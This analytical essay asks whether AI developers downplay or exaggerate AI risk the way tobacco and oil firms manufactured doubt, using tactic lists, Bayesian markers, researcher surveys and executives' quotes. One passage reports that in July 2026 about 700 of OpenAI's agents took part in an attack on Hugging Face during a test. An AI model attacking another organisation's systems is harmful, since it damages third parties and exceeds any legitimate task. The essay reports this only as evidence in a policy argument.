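Registration works only if nobody has seen the results first. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that a technology company can analyse its own data privately and then register the study it likes. AI developers could do the same with tests of their own models. A registered study can also mislead if the company changes its platform while the study is running. Meta and a group of academics registered their studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which made the platform cleaner while the researchers were measuring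 it.

Publishing every study does not stop industrial selection either, since the scientists a company favours may already publish all of theirs. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulation, a second funder that gave out grants at random largely cancelled the company's influence. O'Connor and Freeborn suggest that companies pay into a public body that would choose which scientists to fund, though they admit this body would have to resist pressure from industry.

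## Which signs point to a campaign, and how strongly

Researchers have compiled lists of the tactics companies use to create doubt, partly to help others recognise future campaigns. These lists describe past campaigns well, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular company is running one now.

### The published lists

Goldberg and Vandenberg began with the tobacco industry, listed every deceptive tactic they could document, and then searched for the same tactics and new ones in their other four cases. Five of their 28 tactics appeared in all five cases:

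- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
- recruiting reputable people to defend the company's position
- misrepresenting data
- using exaggerated or absolute language, such as calling research "junk science"
- influencing governments and laws

They argue that these five together are the strongest indication that an industry is manufacturing doubt.

Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications on corporate influence over science and identified 64 tactics in eight sectors, from tobacco to gambling. They grouped the tactics into 19 strategies with five broad aims. Companies try to skew the research, distort how people interpret it, spread the favourable parts, change how policymakers use science, and make themselves look trustworthy. Companies in every sector pursued at least four of the five aims.

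One strategy is to write the rules for what counts as proof. In the 1990s the tobacco industry tried unsuccessfully to get European regulators to disregard any study that did not show a product at least doubling the risk of a disease. Secondhand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20 per cent and of heart disease by about 30 per cent, so even an accurate study of it would have failed this test.

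*The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) analysed 65 papers on how tobacco companies fought taxes and marketing restrictions, and separated the companies' arguments from their actions. The companies argued that a new policy would destroy jobs, reduce tax revenue, enrich smugglers and treat poorer smokers unfairly, and that it would not work anyway. The companies then arranged for other people to make the same arguments. A 1989 Philip Morris document reads, "sometimes we will need to speak as independent scientists, scientific groups and businessmen".

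A later version covers alcohol, food and gambling companies as well. Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, reviewed how other researchers had used the 2016 model. They found that the model, which describes companies predicting disaster, did not fit the alcohol industry's response to road safety policy. The industry had supported measures that would hardly affect its sales, such as education campaigns. A company can therefore resist effective regulation while appearing to cooperate.

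### Why the lists cannot serve as a test

Goldberg and Vandenberg chose their cases because other researchers had already documented them well. Legg and colleagues collected only publications about corporate influence on science, and the 2016 model is based entirely on tobacco. None of this work includes honest firms for comparison, so it doesn't show how often they use the same tactics. A doctor who studied only people with influenza would find that nearly all of them were tired, but would not learn how many healthy people are tired too.

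Later studies have mostly applied the lists to organisations already under suspicion. *Real-World Application of Unhealthy Commodity Industries’ Corporate Political Activity Research* applied the 2023 lists to Portuguese alcohol trade associations, four years after the industry was named as an obstacle to alcohol policy. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* applied the Science for Profit Model to a body funded by Philip Morris International. These studies can show that the lists fit such organisations, but not that they would fail to fit an innocent one.

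The five tactics common to every case are also among the easiest to explain innocently. Most large companies lobby governments, and a firm whose safe product has been condemned by a bad study ought to attack the study's design. Goldberg and Vandenberg accept that the tactics deserve different weights, and give more weight to suppressing information than to hosting conferences. Yet they expect the five shared tactics to provide the most convincing evidence, even though suppression is not one of them. Looking for a tactic that every campaign uses will help to identify most campaigns, but may also flag most honest firms.

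Similar arguments in different industries are hard to interpret. *How to Disrupt Harmful Corporate Political Activity?* points out that gambling and food companies now argue, as cigarette makers did in the 1980s, that the evidence is inconclusive and that the industry is "part of the solution". They may have copied the cigarette makers, or any company facing regulation may make these arguments.

The number of tactics researchers find also depends partly on how many documents they have seen. Legg and colleagues found all 19 strategies in the tobacco industry and 18 in chemicals and manufacturing, where lawsuits had forced companies to release documents, but only 10 in gambling, where lawsuits had not. A low count for an AI company would therefore not show that it isn't running a campaign while most of its internal documents remain private.

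A fair comparison would need to include companies that disputed an alarming study and turned out to be right. It would also need those companies' internal papers, which courts have less reason to force them to release.

### How much a sign should change a belief

A marker is an observable sign that is more common when a campaign of manufactured doubt is under way than when it is not. A counter-marker is more common in candid firms. The strength of a marker depends on its likelihood ratio:

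likelihood ratio = share of campaigns that show the sign ÷ share of honest firms that show it

Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of a campaign by this ratio gives the new odds. The table shows two signs for someone who initially thinks a campaign is 30 per cent likely. All the percentages are invented to show the arithmetic, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Sign (invented figures) | Share of campaigns | Share of honest firms | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the sign is present | Belief if it is absent |
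|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbies against new rules | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| Cancels a study after a bad result | 70% | 5% | 14 | 86% | 12% |

In a group of 1,000 firms, 300 would be running campaigns and 700 would be honest. Lobbying would appear in 270 of the campaigns and 420 of the honest firms, so only 39 per cent of the firms that lobbied would be running campaigns. Cancelled studies would appear in 210 of the campaigns but only 35 of the honest firms, so 86 per cent of the firms that cancelled studies would be running campaigns. Cancelled studies are therefore much better evidence of a campaign than lobbying, though fewer campaigns involve them.

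In this example, learning that a firm does not lobby would lower the probability of a campaign to 10 per cent, because nearly every campaign lobbies. But the absence of a sign matters only if somebody looked for it and would probably have found it had it existed. Lobbying often leaves public records, but a cancelled study may leave none outside the company, so not having heard of one is only weak evidence that no study was cancelled.

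Several weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Five independent signs with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the belief from 30 to about 76 per cent. But a large company with a big public relations budget is likely to lobby, hire well-known scientists and criticise hostile studies whether or not it is honest. If one fact explains all five signs, together they are little stronger than a single sign and should raise the belief only to about 39 per cent. This weakens the case for treating Goldberg and Vandenberg's five shared tactics as strong evidence when they occur together.

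The starting belief matters too. Someone who first put the chance of a campaign at 5 per cent would raise it to only 42 per cent after learning of the cancelled study. So two people who agree on how strong a sign is can still disagree about whether the company is running a campaign.

In Barnes and Bero's study of review articles, authors with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. Researchers can measure such ratios when they have a comparison group. This one covers a single subject and concerns authors' funding, so it can't be carried over to AI companies, but the same method could be used to study them.

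Describing a weak sign more precisely can make it stronger. Every company criticises some studies, so criticism alone is a weak sign of a campaign. Legg and colleagues quote an observation that companies making suspected carcinogens demand animal studies when a substance causes cancer in people but not in animals, and demand human evidence when the animal studies are alarming. An honest firm might have reasons to prefer one kind of evidence, but it would rarely change its preference each time the results changed.

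*Social Studies of Science and denialism* (de Camargo, 2026) discusses cases in which internal documents proved deliberate distortion. In these cases, scientific findings threatened somebody's income, and the argument moved out of science and into the media. The threat to income is very weak evidence of a campaign, since an honest company accused of causing harm also has income at stake. The move into the media is stronger evidence, particularly when a company's scientists don't defend its advertising claims in journals.

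### The dispute over harmful dissent

Philosophers of science have been debating the related problem of how to tell dissent that improves science from dissent that obstructs it. Unpopular views sometimes turn out to be right, as the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers did.

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, avoided judging dissenters by their motives, because scientists who want money or fame can still do good work and because motives are hard to establish. They proposed four conditions that, if all are met, are enough to make dissent harmful:

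- Wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The dissenters are less willing to risk harming producers than to risk harming the public.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The tobacco industry's denials meet all four of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. But de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* that every test proposed so far is flawed, including this one. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS or claim that childhood vaccines are unsafe do great harm, but they are not protecting producers, because drug companies profit from the treatments and vaccines. The test would miss these cases, though this does not refute Biddle and Leuschner, who offered their conditions as sufficient, not necessary.

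De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object that both sides may accept a standard but disagree about whether anyone has broken it, because one side may dismiss as noise what the other considers a signal. Biddle and Leuschner's own example involves this kind of disagreement. Critics of the "hockey stick" graph, which shows temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century, discarded a statistical pattern as noise, and climate scientists replied that it represented global warming. Later researchers checked the calculation and found the critics were wrong, so at least some of these disagreements can be settled.

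In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann conclude that targeting dissent to protect public policy is "both misguided and dangerous". Nash, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, replies that leaving harmful dissent alone is also dangerous, and that targeting it will sometimes be the best option. Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to ‘target’ inappropriate dissent?*, defends the narrower response of revealing that dissent was manufactured. This seems the easiest to justify, because the dissenters can still make their case and the audience learns who is behind the dissent.

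Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, accepts much of the criticism and proposes three replacement conditions. Dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, if it would distribute the risks of error unfairly, or if its standards of evidence are unworkable. The first two depend on ethical and political judgement, as Miller accepts, and people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about what is fair. HIV deniers, for example, believed that the treatments caused the patients' illness.

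The third condition is easier to check from outside. Miller cites a company scientist who fed ladybirds maize genetically modified to contain a toxin, and almost all the ladybirds died after eight days. In the next experiment the scientist stopped recording after seven days and reported that the maize was safe for them. The tobacco industry's rule that a product must at least double a risk fails similarly, because it would have ruled out in advance an effect the size of secondhand smoke's true harm.

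*On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that hidden agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be harmful, and that the core of the problem is skewed science combined with effective publicity.

We can look for a campaign without settling this dispute, because dissent like Fisher's can be harmful without being manufactured. But de Melo-Martín and Intemann's worry about discouraging honest critics still applies. In the invented example, the company still has a one in seven chance of being honest even after the strong sign appears. That evidence would justify demanding the company's records but not accusing its executives of lying.

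### Markers and counter-markers

The ratings in these two tables are judgements, not measurements. "Strong" means that an honest firm would rarely show the sign. The entries in the AI column are descriptions of what each sign would look like, not claims that any developer has shown it.

| Marker | Historical form | Form in AI | Innocent explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives contradict in public what they have been told or have said in private | Philip Morris's president denied a danger to pregnant women that his head of research had described to him | Leaders tell staff that a catastrophe is fairly likely and tell legislators that it is negligible | They changed their minds, or the two statements concern different risks | Strong if the same people made both statements at about the same time |
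| Suppressing the company's own bad results | Philip Morris told a scientist studying nicotine addiction in rats to close his laboratory and never publish | A developer drops a test, or leaves it out of the system card, after it reveals a dangerous ability | The test was faulty, or the details would help attackers | Strong if no better test follows and regulators are not told |
| Changing the standard of proof to suit the result | Chemical companies demanded human evidence when animal studies showed harm, and the reverse | A developer advertises test scores but calls similar tests unrealistic when they reveal danger | The tests differ in quality | Strong if it happens repeatedly |
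| Setting a standard that accurate evidence could not meet | The tobacco industry wanted regulators to ignore any risk that had not at least doubled | A developer opposes any rule until a catastrophe has happened | Premature rules can be costly | Moderate |
| Hiding payments to outside voices | Ethyl's undisclosed consultant wrote an unsigned editorial calling leaded gasoline safe | A developer secretly pays researchers or campaign groups | Poor disclosure rules, or ordinary lobbying habits | Moderate |
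| Giving specialists and the public different accounts | ExxonMobil acknowledged warming in journals and doubted it in advertisements | A system card describes a serious risk that the chief executive denies in interviews | Short statements leave things out | Moderate, but weak if the public version only omits details |
| Attacking critics personally | The lead industry called one researcher an "over-emotional, untrustworthy anti-lead fanatic" | A developer dismisses critics as fanatics or as people seeking money | Some critics do have undisclosed interests | Weak |
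| Calling for more research | Cigarette makers did so for more than forty years | A developer says that loss of control is too poorly understood to regulate | More research usually is needed | Weak |
| Lobbying against regulation | The Tobacco Institute had 70 lobbyists in Congress by 1978 | A developer opposes a safety bill | The bill is badly written | Weak |

Counter-markers are harder to illustrate from history because researchers have studied few candid firms. Most of the cases below show what a company did instead of showing the counter-marker. The fourth column explains how a firm running a campaign could also produce the counter-marker.

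| Counter-marker | Historical case | Form in AI | How a dishonest firm could show it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a damaging result before anyone asks | Exxon's scientists published sound climate research, but the company's advertisements contradicted it | A developer reports a dangerous test result that outsiders did not know about | The result makes the product look powerful, or was about to leak | Strong if publication costs sales or invites regulation, otherwise weak |
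| Letting outsiders choose the tests and publish without approval | Ethyl obtained the right to approve the Bureau of Mines' reports | Independent testers examine a model and publish whatever they find | It picks friendly testers or gives them too little time | Strong |
| Correcting an earlier reassurance voluntarily | Cigarette makers published corrections only after a court ordered them to | A developer announces that an earlier safety claim was wrong | It acts just before a leak | Strong if nobody was about to expose the error |
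| Listing tests before running them | Medical researchers enter trials in a public register | A developer publishes its planned tests and later accounts for each one | It runs the tests privately first | Moderate |
| Protecting staff and researchers who bring bad news | Drug companies cancelled Winkle's contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects | A developer lets departing staff criticise it and funds research that may embarrass it | The protection exists only on paper | Moderate |
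| Saying in advance which result would stop a release | Kehoe promised that sales would stop if anyone showed a danger, but named no judge | A developer publishes the test results that would make it withhold a model | The limits are vague, or it rewrites them when a model reaches them | Weak unless an outsider decides whether the model has reached the limit |

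## Whether the comparison with AI holds

Signs drawn from the tobacco, lead and oil industries help us judge AI developers only if the developers are in a similar position. In *We've been here before!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest argues that they are. She thinks AI companies are probably misleading the public knowingly, and points out that, like tobacco companies, they pay for research, often without much public acknowledgement. Jacob Coxon made a narrower accusation when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were downplaying the potential power of what they were building (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

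The argument for the comparison has four premises:

1. Developers make more money if people believe their systems are safe.
2. Developers know more about the dangers than outsiders do.
3. They tell outsiders less than they know.
4. They hold back in order to delay restrictions on their business.

A drug company running an honest trial also profits from good results and knows more than its patients, so the claims about profit and knowledge can show only whether a company would have something to hide and a reason to hide it, not whether it is misleading the public. Evidence that AI developers do withhold what they know about risk, and why, has to come from what particular companies have said and done.

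### Whether reassurance pays

Causing cancer did not make cigarettes more attractive to buyers, so cigarette makers gained whenever people believed their reassurances. Some AI dangers are different because they are also evidence of ability. A model that could break into a bank's computers could probably also find the weaknesses in the bank's defences, and the bank would pay for that. Other dangers, such as giving false medical advice, only make a model a worse product.

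Several critics think alarm about AI attracts money. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are claiming that their work deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also thinks such warnings impress investors. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the extinction scenarios as "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), and says they tempt developers because they help recruit staff.

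But alarm can also cost AI developers money. According to Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, politicians responded to the latest warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, just when developers needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public.

The table lists these incentives for four kinds of danger. The last column is an inference from them and does not describe what any developer has done.

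| Danger | What admitting it suggests | Who might act on it | Likely temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives false medical advice | The product is unreliable | Customers and patients' lawyers | Understate |
| A model can break into computer systems | The product is powerful | Buyers, investors and regulators | Exaggerate to buyers, understate to regulators |
| A company's own AI agents attack another firm | The product is powerful but the company can't control it | The victim, courts and regulators | Understate, or disclose late |
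| Future systems may escape human control | The company's work is important | Legislators, if they think it could happen soon | Exaggerate while restrictions look unlikely |

AI developers therefore benefit from reassuring people about defects and about anything that could get them sued. When a danger implies that a system is powerful, the message that benefits them depends on the audience. Cigarette makers and oil companies had less reason to vary their message, since almost any admission of harm hurt them.

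### What developers know and outsiders do not

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models and asked three experts to help the state find a better approach. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), concluded that frontier developers know the most about what their models can do and how dangerous those models are. It cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47 per cent for risks, 31 per cent for safeguards and 15 per cent for the effects of models in use.

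A company can score low without hiding anything. Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers may not know how people use their models, especially models that anyone can download. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, so developers control the evidence less completely than Kehoe's laboratory did. But outsiders can't test a model that only the developer's staff can use, and they may never hear about an accident inside the company unless the company announces it.

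It is much less clear that developers have private knowledge about whether future systems could escape human control. If they did, their staff would probably give different odds from independent researchers. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, the Los Angeles Times reports. In interviews filmed by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, gave about half. Smartmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* adds that Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety staff were more likely to agree to take part.

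### What independent researchers think

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four since 2016. It ran the latest in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses, all of whom had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

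AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), based on a survey of 2,778 researchers a year earlier, reported a median of 5 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 people gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

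That 51 per cent is about 760 people out of nearly 20,000 invited, and those who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't. Staff at frontier developers are probably under-represented because their companies now publish less, but that is an advantage here because the survey mostly captures people with less at stake.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an anonymous online summary, describes a University College London survey that used open-ended questions instead of asking for the probability of a disaster. The 3 per cent in its title is second-hand and deserves less weight than the AI Impacts figures, but both results can be right. Someone may put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent when asked for a number, and still name other things when asked what worries them about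 AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics that people have underrated the method because of misunderstandings, perhaps partly due to a terse write-up of the 2022 survey.

Many skilled researchers have also had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Intelligibberish reports that only 21 per cent of experts in one survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an advanced AI system would seek resources and protect itself whatever its goal was. Experts who know the theory worry more, either because it is persuasive or because people who already worry are more likely to read it.

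More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These surveys show that many people who don't run AI companies take the danger seriously, though they can't show how large it is.

### Forecasts and facts

Unlike cigarette makers, a developer who says that AI is unlikely to escape human control isn't denying an established fact. Big Technology argues that the probabilities AI staff quote are guesses that only look mathematical because they are given as percentages. *AI And The Merchants of Doubt*, an essay named after a book by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, calls the tobacco analogy "tempting and treacherous". It argues that the tobacco companies sold doubt after enough was known, while AI is still changing as people argue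 about it.

The AI Impacts survey strengthens this objection. Respondents thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers are unsure why the gap is so large. Exxon's warming forecasts, by contrast, were almost the same as those of independent scientists. If a change of wording can move an expert forecast by 56 years, a developer can take almost any position on the timing without contradicting the evidence.

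The objection does not cover every kind of AI risk. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2025 international scientific review that found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. It found unclear but growing evidence for the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so hacking by AI systems is no longer only a forecast.

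Climate change was also largely a forecast in the early 1980s, yet Exxon later misled the public about how reliable such forecasts were. An AI developer could do the same, but the deception would be harder to prove, because Exxon's scientists had physical models that outsiders could check, while estimates of loss of control rest mostly on judgement. Bommasani and colleagues rightly argue that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm, but physicists could calculate the effects of a bomb, and nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems will behave.

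*AI And The Merchants of Doubt* suggests a way to judge doubt without knowing how large the risk is. Useful doubt comes with a threshold of evidence, an authority that does the testing, veto power and someone responsible if the system fails. Kehoe's promise to stop selling leaded gasoline would have failed this test.

Oreskes, who studied Exxon's documents with Supran, has explained the tactics of doubt campaigns on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit. The Center introduced the interview by saying AI makes it more important than ever to distinguish genuine scientific uncertainty from manufactured doubt. This advice to listeners is not an accusation by Oreskes that AI developers are running such a campaign.

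### How the California report used the old cases

Bommasani and colleagues applied the tobacco and energy cases to AI without accusing AI companies of the same motives. They concluded from the tobacco case that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that someone independent should check it, because cigarette makers distorted even public evidence. They concluded from the energy case that outside experts should assess a company's risks, and that governments can reasonably act on simulations before harm appears.

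They write that they are not suggesting frontier developers share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. They point out that many AI companies have acknowledged the need for transparency and published safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if its models become too dangerous. They add that it is not yet clear whether the companies will live up to these declarations.

Their recommendations depend only on the claims about profit and knowledge. If a company profits from a product and knows more about it than regulators do, it makes sense to check what it says, just as tax authorities audit people they don't suspect of fraud. A reader who thinks AI executives are honest could still accept this use of the tobacco case.

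Some commenters on a draft objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies ever were, because they publish system cards and invite outsiders to attack their models to find flaws. That difference is real, but the Frank Statement also contained generous promises, so promises alone don't distinguish the industries. What a developer publishes when the results are bad would be better evidence.

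The California report's history is less careful than its reasoning. It calls the energy companies' internal evidence "conclusive", although Exxon's 1982 briefing said there was no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun. It also says ExxonMobil's models were 63 to 83 per cent accurate, but in the study by Supran and colleagues that range is the share of forecasts consistent with later temperatures. Neither mistake affects the case for independent checks.

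Bommasani and colleagues also mention a difference that makes the AI case more serious. A smoker can reduce the danger by quitting, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. If developers do mislead people, misleading legislators would therefore matter more than misleading customers.

### The charge that companies exaggerate

Some critics think that AI companies are doing the opposite of what cigarette makers did. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that cigarette makers asked for more evidence about a present harm, while AI executives draw attention to harms that haven't happened. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. He thanks Proctor, the historian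 of the tobacco industry, among others, for help with the article.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the charge but lists three motives that critics attribute to the companies. Critics say the companies may want to make their products sound powerful, distract people from present harms, or bring about "regulatory capture", in this case rules that leave the market to a few large firms.

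*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Parmy Olson's column in The Straits Times, gives two examples to support the sales motive. In 2019 OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous for general release, then released it without any disaster. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a few companies because it could find unknown flaws in widely used software. Olson admits that outsiders can't easily judge the Mythos warning, and the attack by OpenAI's agents three months later suggests that warnings about AI and hacking had some basis. GPT-2 is also weak evidence of a sales motive, because an honestly cautious company will sometimes raise a false alarm.

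Kayser-Bril supports the claim of a distraction motive with a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed proven harms such as discrimination and did not mention the collapse of society. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter warning of extinction from AI. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the letter's words and praised the industry's voluntary rules, and he says she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. He doubts that the executives secretly planned this together and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the extinction story worked.

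The sequence suggests that the warnings caused the change, but doesn't show it. The EU also passed the Act, which classes the models trained with the most computing power as a "systemic risk". If the warnings helped to produce that category, they brought more scrutiny to the developers who were supposed to benefit. Distraction would also have to work differently than it did for Coca-Cola, whose research on exercise offered another explanation for obesity. The possibility of extinction doesn't offer another explanation for a biased hiring program. It can only draw attention away from the program, and Kayser-Bril doesn't measure attention.

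Regulatory capture is a more plausible motive for supporting some rules than others. The bill that Newsom vetoed applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest developers and spared most of their small rivals. Capture would be a much more plausible motive for supporting an expensive licence that every developer needed.

Another version of the criticism doesn't assume a deliberate plot. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years and now seems to believe its own myth about creating technologies that ordinary people can't understand. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat insiders as the experts on AI and confine critics to a "sceptics box". Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, thinks that extinction by 2030 is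 a fantasy and that talk of it has made real harms worse (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). But he also thinks Coxon is well placed to describe what many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. On this view, the warnings may be sincere and mistaken, and also good for business.

### How well the replies work

Alexander gives three reasons for thinking the warnings are not a corporate plot. He argues that researchers without ties to the big companies are just as worried, citing the AI Impacts survey and people who left the industry to campaign. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, for example, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Company leaders also held these fears before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before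 OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Finally, Alexander thinks such a plot would be incredibly stupid, and Big Technology agrees that warnings which provoke calls for a pause are terrible marketing.

The 2013 debate is the best of this evidence, because Amodei can't have been promoting a company that didn't exist yet. He is therefore very unlikely to have invented his fears to attract customers. But the debate doesn't show that the fears are accurate, or that they have no commercial use. Morganroth sincerely preferred his quick test of heart drugs before the drug companies funded him, and that was why they chose him. Investors might similarly favour founders who believe AI will be immensely powerful, because such people build ambitious companies. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the fact that a founder has held the belief for years wouldn't be evidence against it.

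Alexander's survey evidence shows that many outsiders are worried, but with a 10 per cent response rate and few frontier staff, it can't show that they are *just as* worried as insiders, as he concludes. People who leave AI companies are not entirely disinterested either, since critics of the companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs, as Big Technology points out. But few people would give up millions of dollars in the hope of a book deal. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind sensibly invited viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

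The claim that the warnings would be stupid marketing depends on whom they hurt. A warning that hurts the industry could still help the company that gives it, if customers and officials decide that this company is the responsible one. However, Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If alarm were an obvious way to sell AI, he would have a reason to raise it too.

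### Exaggerating one danger while understating another

A company could exaggerate distant dangers and understate present ones, since the two claims concern different events and often reach different people. Kayser-Bril describes a trial in March 2026 over whether social media products were addictive, in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. Meta builds AI models, and YouTube's owner, Google, also owns DeepMind. The trial was not about AI models, so it shows only that companies in this industry still use the old defence of disputing the evidence when accused of present harm.

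To prove both faults, investigators would have to compare private beliefs with public statements separately for each danger. For example, a company's planning documents might treat extinction as negligible even though it reports all its current failures accurately.

Without internal papers, an outsider could look at what a company does about the dangers it advertises. Leaders who believe there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe should be willing to lose sales to reduce it. An outsider could also check whether the company supports rules about distant dangers, which cost it little today, while fighting liability for present failures. Neither sign is conclusive, because a company may think a particular rule is badly written, or that slowing down on its own would only help a more reckless rival. The theory would look much weaker if the company reported its present failures promptly, although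 doing so hurt it, and its private estimates of distant dangers matched its public ones.

Coxon's accusation doesn't fit this pattern, because he thinks developers also understate the future power of their systems. Both accusations could be true of one company if it gives investors, legislators and its own staff different accounts of the same danger.

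## What AI company leaders have said about danger, and to whom

When the head of an AI company changes what he says about danger, he may have changed his mind, he may be addressing a different audience, or his company may have more to gain or lose. If he has changed his mind, he should say the same thing to everyone and be able to explain what persuaded him. If he is adjusting to his audience, he will say different things to different audiences at about the same time. If his incentives have changed, the change in his message will tend to come after a new financial interest, without much new evidence.

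The table quotes the heads of six companies. One of them, Nvidia, mainly makes the chips that the others use to train their models.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Sam Altman, before OpenAI existed | Readers of his blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| January 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | Venture capital event | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
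| May 2023 | Altman | US Senate | "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" |
| May 2025 | Altman | US Senate | Requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" |
| November 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Television | Cigarette and opioid companies "knew there were dangers, and they didn't talk about them" |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Television | "For too long the industry lied" |
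| November 2026 | Amodei | Public and new shareholders | "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" |
| October 2023 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Newspaper interview | AI's risks are as serious as "other major global challenges, like climate change" |
| July 2025 | Hassabis | Podcast | The chance of catastrophe is "definitely non-zero" |
| October 2014 | Elon Musk, before xAI existed | University audience | "we are summoning the demon" |
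| July 2025 | Musk, xAI | Product launch | Even if AI turns out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" |
| July 2017 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (then Facebook) | Facebook broadcast | Talk of doomsday is "pretty irresponsible" |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | Open letter | Superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" |
| June 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Reporters in Paris | "I pretty much disagree with almost everything" Amodei says |

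### Altman before investors and senators

Altman wrote his 2015 post ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. The post and Amodei's 2013 debate are good evidence that neither man invented the fear to sell a product.

In May 2023, Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

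That was milder than what he had told the venture capital audience four months earlier, but it is weak evidence of concealment because the senators had just heard his starkest sentence read aloud. Two weeks later, he signed the public letter on extinction.

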